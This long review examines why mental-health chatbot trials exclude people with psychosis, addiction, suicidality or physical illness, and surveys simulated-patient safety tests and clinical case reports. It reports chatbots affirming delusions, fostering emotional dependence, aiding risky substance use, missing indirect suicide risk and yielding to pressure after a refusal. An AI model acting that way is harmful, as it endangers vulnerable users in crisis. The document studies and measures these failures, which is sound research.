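In a smaller study outside hospital, Comulada's team had eight patients with substance use problems try a rule-based version of Suzy, a health coaching chatbot, in one-hour online sessions. The patients completed tasks such as finding a local support group, and rated the chatbot's usability at 93 out of 100, against a usual benchmark of 68. They wanted it to supplement human support, not replace it.

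The team then built a version of Suzy on a large language model, which needed stronger safety and emergency features. Only experts tested that version, so the study shows that patients liked the safer version but not how they would fare with the riskier one. Comulada and colleagues note that only 6% of Americans with a substance use disorder received treatment in 2021. Many people who try such a chatbot at home will have no clinician to ask about withdrawal, and a trial limited to patients in treatment would leave them out.

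### How physical illness changes a depression score

Five of the nine PHQ-9 questions cover symptoms that physical illness can cause directly: poor sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, trouble concentrating, and moving slowly or restlessly. Suppose a woman in her second month of chemotherapy sleeps badly and is exhausted nearly every day, which scores 3 for each. She is too nauseated to eat on more than half the days, which adds 2. On several days she has trouble concentrating on a book and moves noticeably slowly, which adds 1 for each. Her total is 10, the standard cutoff, although she has neither low mood nor loss of interest and so doesn't meet the criteria for major depression.

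Pain raises depression scores indirectly, by keeping people awake and distracting them. Scores can also fall for physical reasons. When a woman who was never depressed finishes chemotherapy and starts to sleep and eat again, her score may fall by six or seven points with no change in her mood. In a study with no control group, the chatbot would seem to have cured her of depression.

Illnesses and medications can also cause real psychiatric symptoms. An underactive thyroid can lead to depression, and an overactive one to anxiety. Steroids, which doctors often give with chemotherapy to prevent nausea, can cause sleeplessness and agitation and, less often, mania or psychosis. *A clinical trial of cognitive behavior therapy for psychiatric comorbidity* (Abbas, Arooj and colleagues, 2022) attributes chemotherapy patients' psychiatric symptoms partly to medication side effects and partly to distress.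 Breathing exercises might calm someone whose anxiety comes from an overactive thyroid, but that person would still need thyroid treatment.

These are mostly measurement problems, and researchers can often solve them without excluding anyone. As with changes of antidepressant, a large randomized trial will spread these effects about evenly between the groups. Researchers can also choose a scale that relies less on physical symptoms, such as the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS), which was designed for this purpose and has no questions about appetite or poor sleep.

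There is also some danger that a chatbot will give bad medical advice or treat chest pain as a panic attack. But this danger comes from how the chatbot handles medical questions, and it applies to healthy users who fall ill too.

### Chatbot trials in people with cancer

Cancer patients are an important group for these trials because many of them are distressed. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites pooled estimates that 33% of people with cancer have depression and 31% have anxiety. A trial that excludes people with cancer therefore excludes many who could use the help. Researchers can't assume that results from other people apply to cancer patients, as *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* also cautions.

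*Effect of a ChatGPT-based digital counseling intervention on anxiety and depression* (2025) reports a randomized trial of a general-purpose generative chatbot in newly diagnosed cancer patients. The researchers screened 196 people who were about to start chemotherapy and enrolled 160. The 150 in the final analysis had a median age of 64. All participants received the usual education from doctors and nurses, and half could also ask ChatGPT up to ten questions about their treatment.

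Before the second round of chemotherapy, median HADS anxiety scores were 6 in the ChatGPT group and 8 in the control group, and median depression scores were 6 and 9. Each subscale runs from 0 to 21, so these differences are sizable, and using HADS makes it less likely that tiredness or nausea explains them. But patients knew which group they were in, and the ChatGPT group received something the control group did not. Their questions were about cancer treatment, so they may have felt better because they knew what to expect, which would be a real benefit but a different one from psychotherapy.

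Oncologists judged 88.5% of ChatGPT's answers appropriate. Errors were most common on diet and sexual health, which patients may be reluctant to check with a doctor. According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry *Effect of ChatGPT-Based Digital Counseling on Anxiety and Depression in Cancer*, the trial excluded people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression that could interfere with taking part. The stated reason is about participation rather than danger, so someone whose bipolar disorder is well controlled could still be eligible.

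CanRelax, an app for cancer patients in Switzerland, Germany and Austria, has a rule-based chatbot, Lumy, that coaches users in relaxation and mindfulness once a week. Barth, Schläpfer and colleagues (2025) found that the app reduced distress in a randomized trial, *Mobile health intervention CanRelax reduces distress in people with cancer*. The trial was open to adults diagnosed with any type or stage of cancer in the past five years.

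*Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that screened, enrolled and followed participants without direct contact with the research team. The trial excluded people with suicidal ideation and showed them contact details for help. The researchers also removed the question about suicide from the distress scale they used throughout the trial. That is understandable, since nobody was there to respond to a worrying answer, but it meant the trial couldn't detect suicidal thoughts that began after enrollment. The remaining questions, from the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, still count tiredness and poor sleep as distress, although 79% of the sample were having cancer treatment, which can cause both.

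Schläpfer and colleagues examined whether people who felt they were working well with the app also had less distress later. The link was weak, though slightly stronger for agreeing with the app's goals and exercises than for liking Lumy. The analysis included only 117 of 277 participants because the other 160 had not provided enough data. The two groups were similar at the start, but anyone who became too ill to continue is probably among the 160.

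Other trials of AI tools in cancer have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence to meet the psychosocial needs of cancer patients*, a 2026 review, describes a chatbot and video program that reduced anxiety in breast cancer patients having radiotherapy, but only in those under 50. A voice assistant called Nurse AMIE was popular with patients but had no significant effect on their distress. An app called Mika reduced distress, depression, anxiety and fatigue.

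Of the 24 reports on conversational AI for cancer patients that Shen and colleagues reviewed, only four assessed, or planned to assess, safety or adverse events, and eight described what would happen in a crisis. Those numbers come from papers and protocols, and some teams may have had procedures they did not report. Still, if researchers exclude physically ill people from other trials for safety, it is odd that trials designed for these patients so seldom assess it.

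Researchers have begun to study chatbots for people with other physical conditions. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* reports a randomized trial of chatbots, including Woebot, for people distressed by ringing in the ears. Xiao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts*, tested whether three general-purpose chatbots take account of a user's illness and recognize when self-help is no longer enough.

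### People who belong to more than one group

The trials that enrolled one of these groups often excluded the others.

| Chatbot | Whom the trial enrolled | Whom it excluded for health reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Terabot | Stable inpatients with schizophrenia | People in acute psychosis, with an active addiction or with a cognitive deficit |
| Echo | Inpatients with alcohol use disorder | People with another neuropsychiatric disease, cognitive impairment or a family history of mental illness |
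| ChatGPT | People with newly diagnosed cancer | People with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression that could interfere with taking part |
| CanRelax | Adults with cancer | People with suicidal ideation |

A man with schizophrenia who drinks heavily would have been excluded from the Terabot study for his drinking and from the Echo trial for his schizophrenia. If he also developed cancer, he might well have been excluded from the ChatGPT trial too. Comorbidity, which means having two or more conditions at once, is common in all three groups, partly because one condition can lead to another. Some antipsychotic drugs cause weight gain and diabetes, heavy drinking damages the liver, and a cancer diagnosis can bring on depression.

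Echo's rule on family history is especially broad. It would exclude a man with no psychiatric problems of his own if his sister had schizophrenia. A family history raises a person's risk, but most people who have one never develop the illness. The rule may make the sample more uniform, but it also makes the sample less like the people who need treatment for alcohol problems.

A blanket rule can also exclude the people a program is meant to help. According to a registry entry on the website Syfrah, a trial of psychosocial support for cancer patients at Koç University in Turkey excludes people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, substance abuse, depression or anxiety disorders. If the pooled estimates that Shen's team cite applied to the trial's applicants, the depression and anxiety criteria alone would exclude at least a third of them, and nearly two-thirds if nobody had both conditions.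 The real share is probably lower, because many people with high depression or anxiety scores have never been diagnosed, and a severely distressed patient who has never seen a doctor about it could still enroll.

Narrower criteria would deal with most of the risks. A team could exclude people who are currently psychotic or manic, who are likely to have dangerous withdrawal, or who can't explain the study in their own words. It could admit people with physical illnesses and record changes in their treatment. These criteria would let in the accountant, a woman who has been sober for a year and most people with cancer. But somebody has to judge whether an applicant is manic or at risk of a seizure, and a web form can't do that reliably. Excluding people by diagnosis is therefore much easier to justify in a study with no clinicians than in a hospital trial, at least for psychosis, bipolar disorder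 and heavy drinking.

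## Testing chatbots on simulated patients

Stefaniak's team tried Terabot on healthy volunteers before any patient used it. Healthy people can spot confusing instructions, but their conversations don't show how a chatbot replies to a delusion or a suicide plan. Researchers use simulated patients to test this without putting real patients at risk. A simulated patient is a scripted, acted or AI-generated user with a specified condition, which can be one that keeps real people out of trials.

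The simplest way to simulate patients is to have people act. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 resident physicians and psychologists played patients in a crisis and rated ChatGPT's replies, mostly above 8 out of 10. They found the replies less appropriate when they played someone with psychosis.

Playing patients takes up clinicians' time, so some teams write a script instead. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent the same 30 messages to 15 models in November and December 2025. The messages came from a fictional man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and whose odd experiences develop into psychosis. A fixed script gives every chatbot the same messages, but the man's next message doesn't change if the last reply would have calmed or alarmed him. Several of the largest recent tests instead use a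 language model to play the patient, so that the patient can respond to what the chatbot writes.

### One case from start to finish

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play teenagers aged 13 to 17 who talk to general-purpose chatbots. Twelve American clinicians with 2 to 26 years of experience wrote and checked the cases and helped decide what counts as a safe reply. The team published its results in November 2026 but withheld the full scenarios, so Dana, the 15-year-old in this example, is hypothetical.

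A clinician begins by filling in a form about Dana, a simulated patient. Dana has stopped answering her friends and has given away her guitar, there are strong painkillers in the house, and she trusts her aunt more than her parents. The clinician writes Dana's opening message, in which she says only that she can't sleep, and lists the facts Dana may reveal later. The clinician also notes what a safe chatbot would do, such as ask whether Dana is thinking about suicide and help her reach her aunt. A second clinician checks that Dana's age, wording and level of risk are realistic.

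The researchers then split the case into versions that differ only in how Dana behaves. If the chatbot asks whether she has anything dangerous at hand, she says so plainly in one version, and in others she gives a partial answer, dodges the question or denies it. If it suggests calling her aunt, she agrees in one version and declines in another. If it refuses a request, she accepts the refusal, rewords the request or pleads. The versions are identical until she replies, so any later difference comes from her reply or from the randomness in how language models write.

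GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, plays Dana in the short, casual messages of a teenager texting. The conversation runs for up to 20 exchanges. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then grades the transcript against 22 criteria, one at a time. It marks whether each criterion applies and, if so, whether the chatbot passed, partly passed or failed. For example, if Dana is in immediate danger, a chatbot that mentions a crisis line only several messages later doesn't get a full pass.

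To check the model's grading, ten clinicians also scored 30 conversations. The model matched their majority verdict 91% of the time, but most of those verdicts were that a criterion did not apply. The clinicians and the model both graded a reply in only 58 cases, where their agreement was moderate (0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The exact percentages in the results are therefore less trustworthy than the large differences between them.

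### What SAFE-Teen found

The full test had 106 scenarios in 983 versions and produced 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. Every chatbot went through the test twice, once with no added instructions and once with a "teen-aware" prompt. The prompt gave the user's age range and instructions to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence.

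| Failure | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not responding properly to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The prompt lowered the overall failure rate of every chatbot. Without it, rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The prompt worked best on behavior that it explicitly forbade. It did not reduce failures on indirect suicide risk, where a chatbot has to infer the danger from a detail like the guitar. Many failures were omissions. When a patient has recently self-harmed, the chatbot has to check for injuries and suicidal intent, so a warm reply that doesn't ask about them fails.

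The rates in the table overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because a chatbot failed a criterion for a whole scenario if it failed in any version. Each scenario had about nine versions. In the matched conversations, the failure rates without the prompt were 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

Chatbots did worse when the simulated teenager pushed back. Without the prompt, emotional pressure after a refusal raised failure rates by about 12 percentage points on substance misuse and on diagnosing mental illness, and by about 10 on medication advice. A trial with real teenagers couldn't isolate this effect as well, because a person can't reply in two different ways at the same point in a conversation.

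Some chatbots save the reasoning text they produce before replying, which may help explain the failures. When the text mentioned a risk but didn't include a plan for everything the criterion called for, 58% of replies failed, nearly as many as when it didn't mention the risk (66%). When the text contained a full plan, 14% failed. When a chatbot deliberately skipped a step, the reason in the text was almost always that the teenager had already refused.

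### Replies to delusions and mania

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of replies to psychosis and mania in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a false belief or help with a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users in three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Another model scored how concerning the chatbot's behavior was, from 1 to 10.

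Simulated users with psychosis or mania got the most concerning replies, and their conversations worsened fastest. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims got less concerning replies, so the aims alone don't explain the result. The team's explanation is that ordinary supportiveness can reinforce whatever keeps an illness going, as when agreement strengthens a delusion. When the team rewrote the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and let the chatbot continue, its replies over the next five turns improved by only about 0.4 points on average.

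The simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, so these scores measure how far a determined user can push a chatbot, not how often real patients get such replies. The choice of simulator also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02, in a test where it also played the user. When GPT-5 played the user and did the grading, Claude's score worsened to 1.9, which was still better than any other chatbot's score in the original test.

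ChatGPT can respond badly to even a single message with signs of psychosis. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, compared clinicians' ratings of ChatGPT's replies to 79 such messages and 79 similar neutral ones. The odds of a worse rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic messages in the free version and nine times higher in GPT-5 Auto, then the paid default. Ratios of odds look more dramatic than percentages. If 2% of neutral messages got a poor reply, these figures would mean about 47% of psychotic messages did in the free version and 16% in GPT-5 Auto. The researchers ran the test in August 2025, and Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that at least two newer versions had come out since.

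*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of simulated patients. Eighteen people who reported psychological harm from chatbots shared their chat logs, and the researchers gave excerpts to newer models to see how each would reply. They chose harmful passages, and 86% of the scored replies in the original logs showed delusion-linked behavior, such as endorsing a delusion, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4.

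Longer conversation histories made some replies worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after Moore's team added 350 earlier messages. A test of ten or twenty turns could therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for someone who has been talking to it for weeks. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) used a simulated conversation of 116 turns. According to 404 Media, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 performed best.

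| Test | Date | Safest | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* | Tested August 2025 | GPT-5 Auto | Free ChatGPT |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Published 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| *“AI Psychosis” in Context* | Published April 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o, Grok, Gemini |
| Moore and colleagues (delusion-linked behavior) | Published August 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini | Grok 4.20 without reasoning |

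Newer models usually did better, but not always. In Moore's test, the rate of delusion-linked behavior rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for its successor, GPT-4o, then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4. Developers have since released newer models than any in the table, so a team planning a trial would have to repeat such a test on the exact version it meant to use.

### Replies to suicidal users

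*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies published from 2021 to 2025. The chatbots handled very low and very high risk fairly well, but handled intermediate risk badly. In the largest study, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the very high-risk ones. For the questions in between, whether a chatbot answered was not clearly related to the level of risk. Another study tested 29 commercial mental health chatbots, and none responded adequately to a suicidal crisis.

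The newest general-purpose models in the review were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long out of date. Elbarbary and colleagues conclude that safety depends mainly on clinical design rather than the underlying technology, but their evidence suggests that the technology matters too. ChatGPT-4 recognized that a history of depression is more dangerous when the person has access to weapons, while ChatGPT-3.5 did not.

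Newer general-purpose models have done much better. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) reported results for 33 models. Each talked to 200 simulated users, 160 of them at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. On a 100-point score for handling risk, the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 96 and the worst setup got 52. Almost all the models were supportive, but weaker ones often failed to ask the questions needed to judge the danger.

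Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with suicidal, psychotic or manic users. As Axios reported in *Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

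Scoring explains part of the gap between a score of 96 on K-Bench and a 52% failure rate on indirect suicide risk in SAFE-Teen. K-Bench combines many items, including some that nearly every model passes, while in SAFE-Teen one bad version is enough to fail a criterion for the whole scenario. Neither number is the probability that a suicidal person will get a safe reply.

### Severe conditions missing from health benchmarks

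The designers of K-Bench and SAFE-Teen deliberately included severe cases. General health benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, contain very few. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, March 2026), a study from Apple, classified 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks. Suicidal ideation came up in 73 queries and self-harm in 36, together less than 0.7% of the total.

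Most of these queries were posts from an online medical forum. The newest group of benchmarks, which covers conversations with chatbots and data from wearable devices, had only nine queries on suicidal ideation, five on self-harm and four on substance use disorder. Nine queries are too few to establish that a chatbot is safe, since a chatbot that gave a dangerous reply a quarter of the time would still answer all nine safely about one time in 13.

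Tests on simulated patients can omit severe conditions even though there are no participants to protect. One likely reason is that crises are a small share of ordinary use. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, but a random sample of 5,000 users would include only three or four of them. Benchmark designers therefore have to add such cases on purpose. Rajkomar and colleagues propose that designers also report what their benchmarks contain, as trials report who took part.

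### How closely simulated patients resemble real ones

Clinicians usually find individual simulated conversations believable. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians rated the exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and judged 1% clearly artificial.

Simulated patients can be believable individually but too uniform as a group. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared answers to eight questionnaires from 17 models playing patients with answers from real people. At the same total score, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real ones. On the PHQ-9, they tended to report nearly every symptom at a middling level, while a real person with the same score might sleep badly but feel no guilt. The models also overstated severity. Those told they were mildly depressed had a median score of 12, which is in the moderate range.

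This uniformity limits what a test can detect, because if every simulated patient has every symptom, a chatbot that assumes all the symptoms will look as accurate as one that asks about them. Human actors may give less uniform answers. *The Average Patient* also used data on students who had been offered money to fake an injury. These students answered "not at all" to questions about trauma symptoms roughly as often as injured students with the same scores, while every model did so far less often.

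Detailed cases make simulated patients more realistic. When researchers had models act out real people's symptom profiles, the interviews recovered half to two-thirds of the variation in those profiles. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), psychology experts flagged errors in 4 of 30 interviews with patients built from detailed profiles, compared with 16 of 30 when the model had only the raw case and an instruction to role-play. SAFE-Teen's cases are also detailed, but no teenagers checked whether the messages sounded right.

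Researchers have little real data to compare with high-risk simulated patients. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated users' messages with 50 conversations between real people and a chatbot named Amanda, and found that the language overlapped substantially. But the Amanda studies had not allowed people at risk to continue, so the comparison covered only users with no risk, and the K-Bench team had no real conversations against which to check its simulated suicidal patients.

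### Outcomes that require real patients

A simulation can show that a particular version of a chatbot replies dangerously to a known message, which is reason enough to fix the chatbot before a patient uses it. Finding no dangerous replies is weaker evidence that the chatbot is safe, because real patients will write things that no designer thought of. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) concludes that simulated tests can rank models but can't estimate how much they differ.

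Many of these tests are also run through a developer's interface, without the memory, safety filters or crisis links that the finished product may have. Those features could make the product safer, though memory might also make it riskier.

Even a perfect simulation of the conversation would leave out what happens to the patient afterward. If a chatbot suggests that Dana call her aunt, it may pass the test, but the test can't show whether a real girl would have called. A simulated man with bipolar disorder can't lose sleep to weeks of late-night conversations, stop taking his lithium, put off seeing his doctor or recover. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that K-Bench did not measure changes in symptoms or help-seeking, and that doing so would require following real people who use a service.

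## The argument that exclusion protects patients

A simulated patient cannot come to harm. A real one can, and this is the usual reason for keeping people with severe conditions out of chatbot trials. Researchers seldom write the reasoning out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. People with severe mental health conditions need professional care.
2. A chatbot cannot supply that care.
3. Using a chatbot may harm these people directly or delay their care.
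4. Researchers who work remotely cannot detect a crisis and respond in time.
5. Researchers should therefore exclude these people.

Parts of the argument appear in trial protocols. *The effectiveness of a web-based self-help intervention to reduce suicidal thoughts*, the protocol for the Dutch trial of an online self-help course, excludes people with the most severe suicidal thoughts because they need "more extensive care". *Comparing clinical decision-making of AI technology to a multi-professional care team*, a protocol for online cognitive behavioral therapy for depression, excludes people with active suicidal thoughts because the program "is not a crisis resource". Both programs were structured courses, but researchers testing a chatbot could give the same reasons.

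### Replacing care or adding to it

Few people dispute that someone with psychosis, mania or a suicide plan needs professional care. That need matters less as a reason to exclude people by diagnosis alone. An accountant who takes lithium for bipolar disorder, for example, needs someone to prescribe and monitor it, but he already has that care.

A chatbot cannot take a clinician's place, since it can't prescribe lithium or admit anyone to hospital. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an account of an expert panel, quotes panelist C. Vaile Wright as saying there is "absolutely no consensus" that chatbots can replace therapy. But a trial can offer a chatbot in addition to care, as the Terabot study did, so that participants keep the care they already have.

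How much a chatbot could add depends on what care the person already has. A woman who sees her psychiatrist once a month would use it between appointments, while a man who has been waiting four months for therapy would have nothing else. The same is true of the warehouse worker with a PHQ-9 score of 22, who has never talked to a doctor about his mood and would still have no therapist if a trial excluded him. Many people are in a similar position. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite estimates that put the gap between the need for mental health care and its supply at more than 50%.

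Evidence on depression counts against one possible defense of exclusion, that offering self-help to severely ill people is pointless because it doesn't work for them. Lorenzo-Luaces, Johns and Keefe (2018), in *The Generalizability of Randomized Controlled Trials of Self-Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, found that only 29% of trials of self-guided online therapy had excluded people for severe depression, and that the size of the benefit did not depend strongly on whether a trial had done so. They also cite an analysis in which people with more severe symptoms benefited more from self-guided programs.

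The severely depressed people in these trials may have been unusually motivated, because they chose to sign up for self-help. People with complications other than severity, such as anxiety or depression that has lasted for years, may benefit less. Depression with psychotic symptoms is so rare that even the trials that allowed it probably included few people with it. The findings weaken the case for excluding people with severe depression, but they don't show that self-help is useful in psychosis or mania.

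The protocol for online therapy gives a different reason for excluding people with active psychosis, acute mania or severe substance use. It states that they tend to have less insight into their thoughts and would do better with a therapist's support throughout. That may well be right, but it is a reason to give them a therapist alongside the program. Needing care that a chatbot can't provide would justify excluding people only if joining the trial made them lose care or harmed them.

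### Case reports of direct harm

Psychiatrists have begun to publish case reports of patients whose chatbots agreed with their delusions. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. He was having a manic episode with psychotic symptoms, brought on by substance use. Excerpts from his conversations suggest that the chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin do not consider the chatbot the main cause of his illness.

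*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the case of a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behavior. She heard the voices of ancestors and politicians and had delusions of grandeur. Her parents had found thousands of messages to a chatbot over the previous three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

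The chatbot's replies match the girl's delusions closely enough to make it plausible that the chatbot influenced what she came to believe. The match is weaker evidence that the chatbot made her psychotic. She also had cold symptoms, a mild fever, a fast heartbeat and confusion that came and went, which can be signs of a physical illness that affects the brain. She had not slept for a week, which can itself bring on psychotic symptoms. People have long drawn the content of their delusions from their surroundings, including radio and television.

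Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. A man who is becoming manic, for example, may spend all night with a chatbot. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that illness and chatbot use can each affect the other. In their provisional account, a person's existing vulnerabilities and heavy use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors to produce delusional thinking. Case reports fit this account, but they would look much the same if the chatbot had only supplied the content of an existing delusion. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that current evidence can suggest such mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

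Case reports also can't show how often chatbots cause psychosis. Suppose one person in 5,000 develops psychosis for the first time each year. Among 800 million chatbot users, that would be 160,000 people a year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have alarming chat logs. To detect an effect, researchers would have to show that psychosis is more common among users than among otherwise similar people who don't use chatbots.

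Collections of cases don't solve this problem. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) gathers cases mostly from journalism, which favors the most dramatic outcomes. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* numbers its entries as cases, but Case 21 is a letter by experts and Case 22 is a review of other research. Counting each entry as a patient would overestimate the evidence.

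### What the Diel review found

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of research on these harms. It includes 119 articles on chatbots that run on large language models, selected from 3,137 identified. The evidence varies greatly between topics.

| Topic | Articles | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General discussions of harm | 32 | Arguments without new data |
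| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of replies to scripted messages |
| Overreliance on chatbots for mental tasks | 15 | Correlations, interviews and three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 studies of correlations at one point in time |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Six theoretical papers and one scripted test |

The harms most relevant to exclusion have some of the weakest evidence. Nine of the 32 general articles describe chatbots as unsuitable for high-risk patients, but none of the 32 contains new data. None of the seven articles on psychosis measured patient outcomes. The best-supported harm is a loss of mental performance after people delegate tasks such as essay writing to a chatbot, but this harm is not a reason to exclude anyone from a mental health trial.

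Scripted tests show that chatbots can give dangerous replies, but users may ignore them. Diel and colleagues found no research on whether inappropriate replies make users' mental health worse. The US National Eating Disorders Association removed a chatbot from its helpline after it began recommending things like eating fewer calories (Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone, 2024, in *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*). That is bad advice for someone with an eating disorder, and the association was right not to wait for proof of injury, but the incident does not show how many callers followed the advice.

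Many studies have found that people who are emotionally dependent on chatbots are lonelier and more depressed, but this correlation can mislead. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents over time found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomized trial with 981 participants, people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the kind of use they were assigned made no significant difference. Both results suggest that distressed people turn to chatbots, rather than that chatbots cause the distress.

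Diel and colleagues write that they found no randomized trials designed to measure harm causally, although they describe this trial. They point out that such trials are often unethical. But researchers can still assign patients to a chatbot they hope will help and record who gets worse.

The review covered only harms, so it can't be used to weigh them against benefits. It included articles that had not been peer-reviewed and did not rate the quality of any study. Its raters agreed only moderately on which articles to include.

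Better numbers on harm will have to come from other sources. Reiter (2026), in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, asked other people for data on harm to real users and found three sources: incident reports, clinical trials and records from health providers. An incident report can show that something went wrong. Provider records can also show how many patients were at risk, and a randomized trial can show what would have happened without the chatbot.

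Such data are easy to misread. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, describes a Danish study of 54,000 psychiatric patients as finding that chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. The 54,000 includes every patient studied, whether or not a chatbot harmed them. Similarly, Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users (about 0.15%) show signs of severe distress. That is the number of people who were distressed while using ChatGPT, not the number it made worse.

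Generative chatbots have probably harmed some people with severe conditions. The National Academy of Medicine panel thought so too, and said that nobody can yet measure how much harm they have done. The harm may be rare, but a suicide or a manic episode is serious enough to justify precautions against a small risk. None of these reports is evidence against rule-based chatbots.

### Delayed care

A chatbot could also do harm without giving a bad reply. A woman whose depression is getting worse may feel a little better after each conversation and keep putting off a call to her doctor. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that chatbots may postpone referral to a human while a user's depression and suicidal thoughts increase, and that users may not understand that a chatbot can't care for them in a crisis.

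People who are already in treatment may face a related risk. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. A specialist program diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. After six weeks he had improved little and become more secretive. He had gone from spending a few hours online on games and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot.

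This case weakens the idea that a chatbot is harmless as long as the patient also has a psychiatrist. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion works against the treatment, and the psychiatrist may not find out. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. As in the other cases, though, the chatbot may not be the cause. Some people respond poorly to their first antipsychotic, and secrecy is common in people who believe they are receiving coded messages.

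A trial could easily measure delayed care by recording when participants first see a professional. If 40 of 100 people in the control group start treatment within three months, but only 25 of 100 in the chatbot group do, the chatbot is probably keeping people from treatment. If 50 in the chatbot group do, it is probably helping them start, which is possible because a chatbot can also refer people to care. The National Academy of Medicine panel judged that ChatGPT and Gemini do this well, responding quickly when users disclose distress and pointing them to reliable help.

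Excluding people from a trial does little to prevent delays in getting help, because they can still use ChatGPT. The Dutch protocol advises people who are too suicidal or depressed for the trial to seek help elsewhere, and some will. But people often become less willing to accept help as their suicidal thoughts get stronger, a pattern psychologists call help-negation. The advice may therefore fail most often with the people who need help most.

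### What a remote team can detect

Researchers running remote studies can quickly lose track of participants. In *A Direct-to-Public Peer Support Program (Big White Wall) Versus Web-Based Information*, a fully automated online trial for people with depression and anxiety, only 131 of 790 participants completed the main questionnaire at six weeks, so researchers could not have learned from it what happened to the other 659.

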